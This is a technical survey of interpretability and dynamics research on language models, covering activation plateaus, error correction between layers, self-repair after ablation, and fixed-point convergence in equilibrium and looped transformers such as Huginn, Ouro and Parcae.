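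The experiment is weaker evidence for attractors than it looks. A grid point specifies only two coordinates, and the conversion sets all the others to their average values, so the inserted states contain almost no information about the prompt. They may move alike because they are identical in every other direction. The plot also misses any displacement that leaves the plane. A displacement of (3, 0, 0) that turned into (0, 0, 3) would look like a complete return in a plot of the first two coordinates. Measuring the distance in all 4,096 dimensions would show whether the displacement had actually shrunk. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that their method may not show how the network responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in states from other inputs.

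### Activation plateaus and stable regions

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel rotated early hidden states of GPT-2 small in random directions. The model's predicted probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started instead from random states with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed immediately. Real states, unlike typical random ones, therefore lie on activation plateaus.

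They also reported that the plateau was shorter toward another real state than in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because follow-up work suggested that the choice of random directions might explain much of the difference.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real states instead. They took two prompts, A and B, and replaced A's last-token state after the first layer with

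A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. They measured how far the final hidden state moved from its original position and divided this by the distance at α = 1. For prompts that differed only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in", the curve was flat at both ends with a sharp jump between them. For prompts with similar meanings, it was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions.

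They repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so the transformer architecture alone does not produce the plateaus. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models behaved similarly, but Gemma was an exception.

These regions are much larger than the pieces on which a ReLU network is exactly linear. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of neuron gates changed sign along a path that crossed one visible boundary. Stable regions could therefore serve as the coarse units of explanation described in the first section, but Janiak and colleagues did not estimate how many regions a model has.

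### Pure and mixed directions

One explanation for plateaus is error correction. Many researchers believe language models use superposition, representing more features (such as "French" or "past tense") than the state has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly activates others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress this interference without suppressing real signals. It should therefore respond more strongly to a disturbance along one feature direction than to an equally large disturbance spread over several.

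Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They obtained one set of candidate feature directions by averaging the difference between hidden states over at least 30 matched prompt pairs, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated the state at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards each direction and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum changes.

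They then rotated the state towards mixtures of two directions. Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for the pure directions, and let φ set the proportions of the mixture, with φ = 45° for equal parts. They fitted an exponent p to the measured plateau-breaking angles α of the mixtures:

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

If p = 2, mixing the directions gives no extra protection. For example, if both pure directions break the plateau at 30°, an equal mixture also breaks it at 30°. With p = 2.3, the mixture breaks it at 31.5°. As p goes to infinity, the mixture's breaking angle approaches 45°, because in that limit the plateau breaks only when one component reaches its own threshold.

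| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt pairs | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between randomly paired states | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct hidden states from a few active features. MELBO searches for directions that have a large effect on later layers. p was above 2 for all three kinds of candidate features and close to 2 for the three controls. For the matched-pair directions, p was also above 2 in five other models, and it fell gradually to about 2 as the directions were rotated towards random ones.

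The difference between pure and mixed directions is consistent but small, about 1.5° in the example. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent p may be higher because their candidate directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features.

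A purely linear response could also give p above 2 for a single pair, if the two directions push the later state in partly opposite ways. A cosine of −0.1 between their effects would give about 2.4. Repeating the measurement with one direction reversed could test this explanation, since p should then be about 1.8.

Even a reliable p above 2 describes only the shape of the plateau's boundary, not whether states inside the plateau converge. A high p is also not enough to identify a feature, since preliminary searches for high-p directions found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

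### What a flat response can mean

A network that copies a number u unchanged through every layer and outputs tanh(10u) gives almost the same output for u = 0.5 and u = 0.6, but its output changes sharply near u = 0. The final state of the cubic map behaves the same way. However, the cubic map shrinks the gap between the two runs almost to nothing, while the copying network keeps it at 0.1 until the output. Only the cubic map has attractors, so we can't tell from the output alone whether a network has them.

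Showing that a perturbed state returns requires measuring its distance from the undisturbed state at every layer, in all dimensions, and comparing that distance with the initial displacement. The relative distance that Janiak and colleagues plot doesn't do this. Suppose A and B are 10 apart after the first layer and 200 apart after the last. If the layers copy a displacement of 3 unchanged, it is only 1.5% of the final distance between A and B, so the curve looks flat even though the state hasn't returned.

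Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, tracked the full distance for a different kind of disturbance. They rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to four bits, which introduces errors at every layer, and compared the hidden states with those of the original model. If e is the error that enters a layer and Δ is the resulting change in the layer's update, then

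‖e + Δ‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖Δ‖² + 2⟨e, Δ⟩

Suppose e has length 10 and Δ has length 4. If they are perpendicular, the error grows to 10.8. If their cosine is −0.2, the last term is −16 and the error stays at 10. The error shrinks only if the cosine is below −0.2.

In the trained model, Δ tended to oppose e. Over the first 48 layers, this opposition cancelled about half of the growth that Δ alone would have caused. When Chen and colleagues made Δ perpendicular to e in layers 17 to 48 without changing its length, the final relative error nearly tripled. In a randomly initialised model, Δ barely opposed e, and the final error was 5.5 times as large. Training therefore makes the network counteract errors, but here this only slowed their growth. These results do not rule out a return to the original trajectory after a single displacement, because rounding keeps adding new errors.

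A displacement can also persist but have little effect because later layers respond little to its direction. One can test for this by restoring the undisturbed state at a late layer. If the output hardly changes, the remaining layers were responding little to the displacement. In Qwen3-32B, the error that reached the output layer had rotated the normalised state by 12.5° on average, but the most likely next token changed at only 8% to 13% of positions, and average benchmark accuracy fell by 0.43 points. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this robustness to the output layer, which largely preserves the scores of the top-ranked tokens.

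Normalisation can also flatten the response, because a fixed displacement matters less as the residual stream grows. Chen and colleagues found that changes in the stream's length offset 18% of the growth in squared relative error, compared with 63% for opposition. To test whether normalisation causes a plateau, one can hold the normalisation factors at their undisturbed values and see whether the plateau disappears, or remove normalisation altogether. A version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm has nearly the same plateaus as the original.

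Finally, a softmax can saturate. If one of two scores leads by 10, its softmax weight is 0.99995, and reducing the lead to 8 lowers the weight only to 0.9997. Measuring scores or hidden states instead of probabilities avoids this problem at the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found p above 2 with both kinds of measurement. To check for saturation inside attention, one can hold the attention outputs fixed while varying the displacement. In GPT-2 Large, this barely affects the plateaus, whereas fixing the MLP outputs removes them.

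The best evidence for attractor-like behaviour is that plateaus become flatter as more layers separate the displacement from the measurement. The cubic map's plateaus also flatten with more steps, because each step brings states in the same basin closer together. But a transformer could also flatten the curve by enlarging the differences between regions, so "plateau" is a more accurate word than "attractor" until someone shows by measurement that distances within a region shrink.

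### Layers that write against each other

Adjacent layers partly cancel each other's updates, which could explain why displacements grow slowly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2025) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the updates of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while those of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively aligned. Scaling up one layer's update made the next layer oppose it more strongly.

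Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer uses context to remove the wrong ones. They support this with the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the next layer's Jacobian, computed without the skip connection. Along the directions most prominent in the previous update, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 (complete removal) and 0.5 (reinforcement). Once the skip connection is included, a small displacement along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5 grows at least 1.5-fold. So the layer is not contracting in the 2-norm, although about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are negative.

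To test whether the next layer responds to the content of an update, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, replaced the update with a random vector of the same length and reran the next layer. In the six models with clear cancellation, damping at the rate for random vectors would produce 55% to 70% of the cancellation. Most of the rest also occurred for random vectors drawn to match the previous layer's typical updates, leaving at most 12% specific to the actual update. In models with weak cancellation, random vectors accounted for only 40% to 50%, which met a criterion they had set in advance for rejecting their claim that most of the damping is generic. But these models damped vectors matching the typical updates even more than the actual updates. The MLPs also damped the parts of an update that improved the prediction at nearly the same rate as the parts that worsened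 it, which is hard to reconcile with selective removal.

They traced the damping to the activation function. Each neuron in a gated MLP reads two numbers from the stream, passes one through a function such as SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other. SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs, so a gate input of −1 gives −0.27 instead of zero. If the neuron's output weights point roughly the same way as the weights that read the second number, a negative gate input makes the neuron subtract a little along the direction it reads. Setting these negative values to zero in one MLP of Llama-3.2-1B changed the average cosine from −0.22 to 0.03. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) similarly finds that most neurons write against the direction they read.

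Generic damping helps explain why errors grow slowly, but not why plateaus have sharp edges. If a layer removed 20% of every displacement, all displacements would shrink by the same factor and the response curve would be a straight line. A plateau requires damping that weakens or turns into amplification once the displacement exceeds a certain size.

### Self-repair after ablation

Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with the component's output on other text, to measure how much the model depends on it. The effect is often smaller than expected because later components compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's score minus the change in the ablated component's direct contribution. If a component directly adds 0.5 to the score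 and removing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Self-repair occurred in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a component often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalisation scales up what remains. For instance, if the correct token's score is 15 and the remaining contributions grow by 2%, the score gains about 0.3. This offsets more than half of a direct loss of 0.5, even if no other component changes its output.

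*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that self-repair can be simpler than the term suggests, with no need for the model to detect damage and respond to it. In four models that judged statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two neurons per model that carried about half of the signal for the answer, then varied this signal gradually from its normal value to the opposite one. Of 81 later components, 68 responded approximately in proportion, and 52 of these opposed the signal. These 52 already opposed it in the intact model, so removing the signal removed what they were opposing. Ahmad and colleagues had selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for others. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for a different setting.

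These results matter for methods that treat layer contributions as simply additive, because later contributions depend on earlier ones. Suppose component A adds 5 to a score and a later component always subtracts 40% of what A adds. Adding up direct contributions correctly credits A with 5, but ablating A lowers the score by only 3, because the later subtraction of 2 disappears too.

A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer's output may find a feature that the next layer largely cancels. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this cancellation might also explain why steering a model, by adding a feature direction to its hidden state, often requires very large additions. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's steering test did not settle this question.

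### Predicting errors from the trajectory

A trajectory can be useful for detecting errors even if it has no attractor. *Truth as a Trajectory*, mentioned in the first section, classifies reasoning by how the hidden state moves between layers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tests whether adding the state's location improves this method. The model reads a question with each possible answer, and a separately trained detector uses the hidden states to choose the correct answer.

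The movement detector uses only the differences between successive states. The combined detector also uses two simplified descriptions of the state's location in six middle-to-late layers. One assigns the state to one of 128 learned regions, and the other keeps its direction in each layer but discards its length. The table compares the average accuracy, in per cent, of these detectors and a linear classifier that uses the full state at a single layer. Each was trained on one benchmark and tested on others, using Llama 3.1 8B.

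| Training benchmark | Location, one layer | Movement | Movement and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQa | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

Location clearly adds to movement, raising accuracy by 7 to 12 points. It is less clear whether movement adds to location. Movement alone beats the single-layer classifier in five of six rows, but it uses a more complex detector and information from every layer. The main ablation starts with movement and adds the two descriptions of location, so it doesn't show how well location works alone. When the three parts scored answers separately, each got some questions right that the other two missed, but this can happen by chance even if one part adds little.

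Movement is the difference between successive states, so it contains no information that the full states lack. Any advantage must come from making the relevant pattern easier to learn or from removing misleading information. The paper argues for the second, because the subtraction removes details of wording that stay constant across layers. A classifier trained on one benchmark might otherwise rely on those details and fail on another.

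The 128 regions are not evidence of basins either, because the training procedure would divide even a smooth cloud of states into regions. They do contain some information about correctness. On Story Cloze, predicting whether an answer was correct from its region alone was 88% accurate, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common label. On FACTOR-expert, a factual test, the figures were 76% and 75%.

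The combined detector compares supplied answers and has not been shown to judge a single answer on its own. On three of four factual tests, it was less accurate than choosing the answer to which the language model gave the highest probability. In *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, Gupta and Kumar apply a related idea during text generation. They monitor the state of one layer from token to token. If it abruptly reverses direction and an entropy test also signals a problem, they roll back the generation and steer the model differently. An 8-billion-parameter model using this method solved 44% of the problems in the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark.

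## Fixed points in recurrent, equilibrium and looped models

Some architectures, unlike ordinary transformers, apply the same map many times, so their fixed points and long-run behavior are well defined.

### How fixed points explained a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates its state by h_new = F(h, x), where x represents the current word. The state keeps changing as long as words arrive, so fixed-point analysis holds x constant. To explain how such networks classify reviews as positive or negative, Maheswaranathan and colleagues set x to zero and searched numerically for states that minimize ‖F(h, 0) − h‖². The resulting points, where the state stays fixed or barely moves, lay close to a line.

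The next step was to compute the Jacobian at each of these points. Its eigenvalues give the share of a small displacement that remains after each word. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, 0.1% of a displacement is left after ten words, but with 0.99, 37% is left after 100. At each point one eigenvalue was close to 1, and its eigenvector pointed along the line. Displacements in most other directions shrank quickly, so the state returned to the line after each word but kept its position along the line.

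Positive words pushed the state one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and the output layer measured its position. If "excellent" moves the state by +2 and "slow" by −1, a review with both words, in either order, ends near +1 and the network classifies it as positive. This is the running tally from the first section. It replaces hundreds of numbers with one, and it can be tested by pushing the state in different directions, because only pushes along the line should change the answer.

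Like a system with two attractors, a network with such a memory cannot be contracting.

### The Banach fixed-point theorem

Suppose a map F sends a closed set of states into itself and multiplies the distance between any two of them by at most L, with L < 1. Banach's theorem states that F has exactly one fixed point z* in the set, and that repeated application from any starting state z_0 in the set obeys

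‖z_k − z*‖ ≤ L^k ‖z_0 − z*‖

With L = 0.9, at most 3.4% of the initial error is left after 32 loops. With L = 0.99, the bound is still 72%.

In practice z* is unknown, but one can measure how far the next loop would move the state. By the triangle inequality,

‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖z − F(z)‖ + ‖F(z) − F(z*)‖ ≤ ‖z − F(z)‖ + L ‖z − z*‖

and therefore ‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖z − F(z)‖ / (1 − L). If L = 0.9 and the next loop would move the state by 0.001, the fixed point is at most 0.01 away. This turns a small step into a stopping rule with a guarantee, but only if L is known. The map u → u + 0.001 also takes small steps, and it has no fixed point at all.

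The earlier bound ℓ/c on the effect of a changed input becomes ℓ/(1 − L) here, where ℓ limits how far a unit change in the input can move the result of one loop. With ℓ = 1 and L = 0.99, a unit change in the input moves the fixed point by at most 100. A model can therefore converge for every input and still be very sensitive to changes in it.

### Equilibrium models

In 2019, Bai, Kolter and Koltun proposed the deep equilibrium model, which defines its hidden state as the solution of z = f(z, x) and leaves it to a numerical solver to find that solution. Training differentiates the equation itself instead of the solver's steps. If J is the Jacobian of f in z at the solution and θ the weights, then

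dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ

so memory does not grow with the number of steps. But an arbitrary f may have no solution, or several.

A year later, Winston and Kolter removed this problem for layers of the form z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1. They build W as

W = (1 − m) I − AᵀA + S

with A arbitrary, S antisymmetric and m > 0. Then vᵀWv ≤ (1 − m)‖v‖² for every v, which is a one-sided Lipschitz condition. Take two inputs that differ by Δx, with solutions that differ by Δz. The inequality behind the convex potential layer gives

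‖Δz‖² ≤ ⟨Δz, WΔz + UΔx⟩ ≤ (1 − m)‖Δz‖² + ‖Δz‖ ‖U‖ ‖Δx‖

and hence ‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m) ‖Δx‖. For equal inputs the right-hand side is zero, so there can be only one solution, and the theory of monotone operators shows that one exists. For different inputs it is a Lipschitz bound. With ‖U‖ = 1, m = 0.5 and an output layer of norm 1, the whole model has L = 2, and a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.177.

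Jafarpour and colleagues derived a similar guarantee in 2021 for the norm that takes the largest absolute entry. It requires that, in every row i, W_ii plus the sum of the absolute values of the other entries be at most some γ between 0 and 1. The Lipschitz bound is then ‖U‖/(1 − γ).

Repeatedly applying a layer can fail to find its fixed point even when that point is unique. For example, z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b) with W = −10, U = 1, x = 11 and b = 0 has the unique solution z = 1, but repeated application from 0 alternates between 11 and 0. Moving only a tenth of the way toward the layer's output at each step gives 1.1, 0.99, 1.001 and converges to 1.

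The results above do not cover ordinary attention. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (Lam, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for a single attention head, applied repeatedly as Z_{k+1} = F(X + Z_k), to converge to a unique fixed point. It assumes that the matrices X and Z each have norm at most 1. One term of the bound is in effect the norm of the attention matrix, which for n tokens is 1 if every token spreads its attention evenly and √n if each attends to a single token. In the single-token case with n = 1,000, meeting the condition requires a value matrix with norm below about 0.03. Lam's trained model has only 8 numbers per token, and the theorem does not cover it because it adds F to the old state.

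### Huginn converges and Ouro does not

A looped language model passes its hidden states through the same block of layers several times before predicting a token. Some models have separate layers before and after the loop, and some feed the original input back in at every pass, a technique called input injection or recall. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and measured how far each state was from the previous one.

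| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Loops in training | Input injection | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no | no |
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | yes | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes | yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | yes | yes |

The loop counts for the last three are averages, because training varied the depth.

*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* compares Huginn and Ouro more precisely, using a Lyapunov exponent for every dimension of the state. A loop that looks settled may converge slowly, keep disturbances the same size, or be weakly chaotic, and comparing successive states cannot reliably tell which. Huginn converged in all dimensions. Ouro was mildly chaotic, with some disturbances growing over the measured loops. The largest exponent in eight Huginn checkpoints showed that convergence appeared early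 in training and persisted.

In both models, large expansions in some parts of the loop nearly cancel large contractions in others. If one part stretches a disturbance 8-fold and another shrinks it to a tenth, the loop multiplies it by 0.8. If the second part shrank it only to 0.13, the factor would be 1.04 and the disturbance would grow. In Huginn, the cancellation is almost entirely between the layer that injects the input and the first block after it. In Ouro, it is spread over 25 sublayers. The late layers act differently on different directions, but the normalisation acts on all directions alike, so the exponents still vary widely.

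The difference matters in practice. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, found that Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 20% from its peak when they ran it for eight loops. Ouro's drift shows only that four loops is not an arbitrary stopping point, not that the model works badly at four.

### Why injecting the input helps

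Blayney and colleagues explain part of the effect with a formula from the work on Parcae:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e)

Here e is the injected input and R contains the nonlinear part of the block. Without injection, A is the identity and the linear part preserves every disturbance. An injection layer replaces the identity with a learned matrix. The spectral radius ρ(A), the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues, starts below 1 under a common random initialisation. In three retrofitted models it was still below 1 after training, at between 0.45 and 0.52. *Parcae* (2026) reports that ρ(A) was 1 or more in training runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in those that converged.

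In the update x ↦ Ax + R(x), the linear part A does not by itself determine whether a fixed point is stable. In one dimension, A = 1 with R(x) = −0.5x gives a stable factor of 0.5, while A = 0.5 with R(x) = x gives an unstable factor of 1.5. Huginn and Ouro normalise the whole residual stream, so this formula does not apply to them.

Blayney and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled experiment. They replaced A in a 140-million-parameter Parcae model with a single number, which also excludes transient growth in the linear part, and trained one model for each of several values, using at most 16 loops. With the value set to 0.25, prediction quality stayed steady far beyond 16 loops, but with it set to 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse. In randomly initialised 12-layer models, no design without injection was stable, and Ouro's arrangement of normalisation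 layers was unstable even with injection.

Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, saw a related effect when they converted the ordinary pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B into a looped model. The second and third passes predicted text slightly worse than the first. When they injected the original embeddings back in, using a single learned weight, both later passes became slightly better than the first. This shows that injection makes later loops useful in this model, but it doesn't show that the model has a fixed point.

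The training schedule also matters, because training with a fixed number of loops doesn't penalize a model for getting worse if the loop continues. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, trained one small model with exactly four loops and another with a random number of loops averaging four. The first model's loss rose from 1.97 at four loops to 2.50 at sixteen, while the second's was about 1.88 at both depths.

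### Tokens converge at different depths

Logan also measured convergence token by token, in a model with 57 million parameters and an average training depth of eight loops. A token counted as still moving if its predicted probabilities changed between successive loops by more than 0.001, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The median token stopped moving by about loop 6. A third were still moving at loop 7, 10% at loop 8 and 0.1% at loop 16. Whitespace settled first and content words last.

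The loss stopped improving at loop 8 and stayed flat up to loop 32. The changes in the states shrank along with the changes in the predictions, so the computation had finished. The flat loss alone would not have shown this, because states can keep moving without affecting the predictions. Marchenko and colleagues also found that loops five to eight of an Ouro-style model changed the loss by 0.01 or less, but without a measurement of the states, this does not establish a fixed point.

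Convergence provides a simple stopping rule. Logan froze each token once its predictions settled and matched the quality of eight loops with an average of 4.94 loops. A small classifier trained to predict when to stop needed 7.99 loops, presumably because it had to infer from a single state what the rule measures directly. The rule reduced average depth but not running time, because the test program still computed the frozen tokens. Perfect batching would give a speedup of about 1.5×.

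*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies Huginn, which is about 60 times larger, and counts a token as converged once no later loop changes its state by 2% or more. Later tokens often converged before earlier ones, and the rank correlation between position and convergence depth was only 0.14. This weak correlation suggests that many tokens depend little on the parts of the context that are still changing. Attention lets each token read the earlier ones, so a token that depended heavily on them would probably converge only after they did.

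Convergence also saves memory. A looped model normally stores separate attention keys and values for every loop, but if the states settle, later tokens can use only the final set. Huang and colleagues report that keeping only the final set barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but makes Ouro's accuracy collapse. They prove that using the final set leads to the same fixed point as using every loop's set if the context converges and the current token's update is a contraction. They assume this contraction and do not verify it for all inputs.

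The states of a few tokens never settle. Some orbit, and others, called sliders, keep moving in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found such behavior in 0.02% of Huginn's tokens on GSM8K, and in 0.14% when a long persona description preceded the question. With that prompt, 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. Their test counts a token as reaching a fixed point if 90% of the states are within about 18° of the last one, so a small orbit would pass. They caution that the exact percentages depend on thresholds chosen by eye.

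### What the layers do at a fixed point

At a fixed point of the whole loop, individual layers can still change the state, as long as a full pass returns it to its starting value. Suppose the loop consists of two layers, B₁ and B₂, and that B₂(B₁(z)) = z. Let y = B₁(z). Then B₁(B₂(y)) = B₁(z) = y, so y is a fixed point of the same loop started one layer later. The state after each layer is therefore the same on every pass, and the layers move the state around a closed path. Blayney and colleagues prove this for any number of layers and observe such paths in the retrofitted Llama. As the states converge, the attention patterns must converge too.

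This helps interpretability researchers, because a description of one pass then holds for all later ones. Blayney and colleagues compared the passes with the stages previously found in ordinary transformers, where early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers form representations useful for classification, and late layers refine the next-token prediction. One pass through Ouro resembled a pass through all the layers of a Llama model. In the retrofitted models, the loop repeated the middle stages of the original models, while the layers outside the loop performed the first and last stages. Huginn's mixing pattern did not resemble that of any known ordinary model.

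Ouro has no layers after the loop, so each pass must end in a state that the model can use to predict a token. On later passes, the first layers moved the state away from this form, and accuracy measured inside the pass fell and then rose again. Ouro's stages drifted beyond its trained depth, while those of the retrofitted Llama stayed the same. These results summarize what layers do on average and do not identify what any particular fixed point represents, whereas position on the line represented sentiment.

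### Attractor Models

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, build the fixed point into a language model. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer proposes an output embedding y_0, and a smaller network refines it by

y_{t+1} = T(y_t, y_0)

A solver approximates the fixed point and stops when the next step would change the embedding by less than a set fraction of its length, about 0.0002. By the bound above, the remaining error is then at most 0.2% of that length if L = 0.9 and 2% if L = 0.99.

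Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's convergence theorem is Banach's theorem on a ball of states, which assumes that T maps the ball into itself and contracts there. They say that a trained transformer block is not guaranteed to satisfy this assumption, although the Jacobian at the fixed points they examined generally had a norm below 1. For a smooth map, a norm below 1 at a fixed point implies that the map contracts on some ball around it, but the ball may be tiny and the proposal y_0 may lie outside it.

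They also argue that training itself keeps the model stable, because the exact gradient contains (I − J)⁻¹ and grows without limit as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1. But an eigenvalue can also leave the stable range through −1, where the corresponding factor is only 1/(1 − (−1)) = ½. In addition, the two smaller language models were trained with an approximation that replaces the inverse with the identity, so the gradient used to train them lacks the term that grows near 1.

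With 770 million parameters, the Attractor Model had a lower perplexity (12.09) than Parcae (12.49) or an ordinary transformer (13.08). Injection was again essential for convergence. In a 60-million-parameter version, 99.7% of tokens converged when the refining network received y_0 at every step, but only 12.4% did when y_0 was only the starting state.

After training, one refinement step gave the best results at every size, and the proposal alone was nearly as good. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization. The fixed point shapes what the transformer learns, but the trained model starts close to it and so does not carry out a long computation to reach it.

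### Stable wrong answers

A model that has converged has stopped changing its answer, but that answer may be wrong, so a stopping rule based on convergence can accept an incorrect solution. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term "spurious fixed point" for a stable state that decodes to an incorrect solution. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found such states in the hierarchical reasoning model, a small recurrent network that solves puzzles. For one puzzle, the paper mapped a correct and an incorrect attractor with a clear boundary between them. The model reached the solution in one or two steps when it started closer to the correct attractor, but when it started closer to the incorrect one, it stayed there for a long time or forever.

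Some designs guarantee that a fixed point exists but not that it is unique. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) repeatedly updates a list of probabilities for each unknown, such as the digit in a Sudoku cell. A continuous map from the set of all such lists into itself always has a fixed point, whatever the model's weights. Which one the model reaches depends on training, and repeating the update may not reach any. For example, the map p → 1 − p has the fixed point 0.5, but repeating it from 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8.

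Even when a looped model converges, errors in earlier loops can still affect its output. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied errors from storing Huginn's keys and values at low precision. In one test, errors confined to loop 8 changed the output about 870 times as much as a linear approximation predicted, while errors confined to single loops from 25 to 32 had close to the predicted effect. Measuring sensitivity only near the fixed point would have missed the large effect at loop 8.

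### What contraction forgets

Strong contraction removes the influence of the starting state. This is useful for Huginn, which starts from random noise. But a model without input injection receives its input only through the starting state, so if it contracts everywhere, it eventually gives the same answer for every input.

Such a model could still have several attractors and use the input to choose between them. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) shows that, under a mild assumption, for almost all weights no fixed point has a Jacobian eigenvalue of exactly 1. The fixed points are therefore isolated, and a bounded set contains only finitely many for the input to choose between. (The line of fixed points in the sentiment networks is thus best understood as approximate, with eigenvalues near 1.) As a trajectory converges to an attracting fixed point, the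 derivative of the final state with respect to the input shrinks exponentially, so training gets almost no signal about which basin to choose. With input injection, the fixed point can move continuously with the input.

Labovich tested this on chess, Sudoku and prefix sums, a task that asks at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. Models without injection scored zero on prefix sums when trained on 32 bits and tested on 512. Injection combined with normalisation after each loop gave the most reliable results across the tasks, as the theory predicted.

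Even with injection, contraction may limit what a loop can compute. For example, a loop can compute prefix sums by having each position combine its own bit with its left neighbour's current answer. After at most 512 loops, every position is correct, whatever the starting state. But an error at the first position moves right without shrinking, so the map does not contract in the largest-entry norm. If every loop shrank differences to 90% of their size, the first bit's influence would fall to about 4 × 10^−24 by the time it reached the last position. This argument rules out only this algorithm, because attention can read distant positions directly. The example also shows that a loop can converge from every starting state without shrinking distances at every step.

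Yang and colleagues found a conflict between stability and usefulness in small transformers trained to add four-digit numbers. With normalisation only inside the residual branch, the models worked at first, but their states grew and accuracy later collapsed. With normalisation around the whole update, the states stayed bounded but settled at values that gave wrong answers. Their remedy, STARS, varies the number of loops and penalises the spectral radius of the loop's Jacobian. It reduced Ouro's loss of accuracy after eight loops from about 20% to 8%.

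The penalty does not guarantee convergence, because small eigenvalues ensure stability only near an actual fixed point. Elsewhere the Jacobian changes from loop to loop, and disturbances can grow, as in the earlier example of alternating layers. The penalty may also reduce accuracy on other tasks. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reimplemented STARS because no official trained model was available. It found that STARS limited the decline on GSM8K but substantially reduced accuracy on MMLU and WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning.

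Stable loops are not necessarily weaker overall. *Part I*, from the Institute of Foundation Models, compared a Huginn-style and an Ouro-style model with equal parameter counts, data and computation, and the Huginn-style model did better overall. The two designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stability. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling to a fixed point helps or restricts reasoning.
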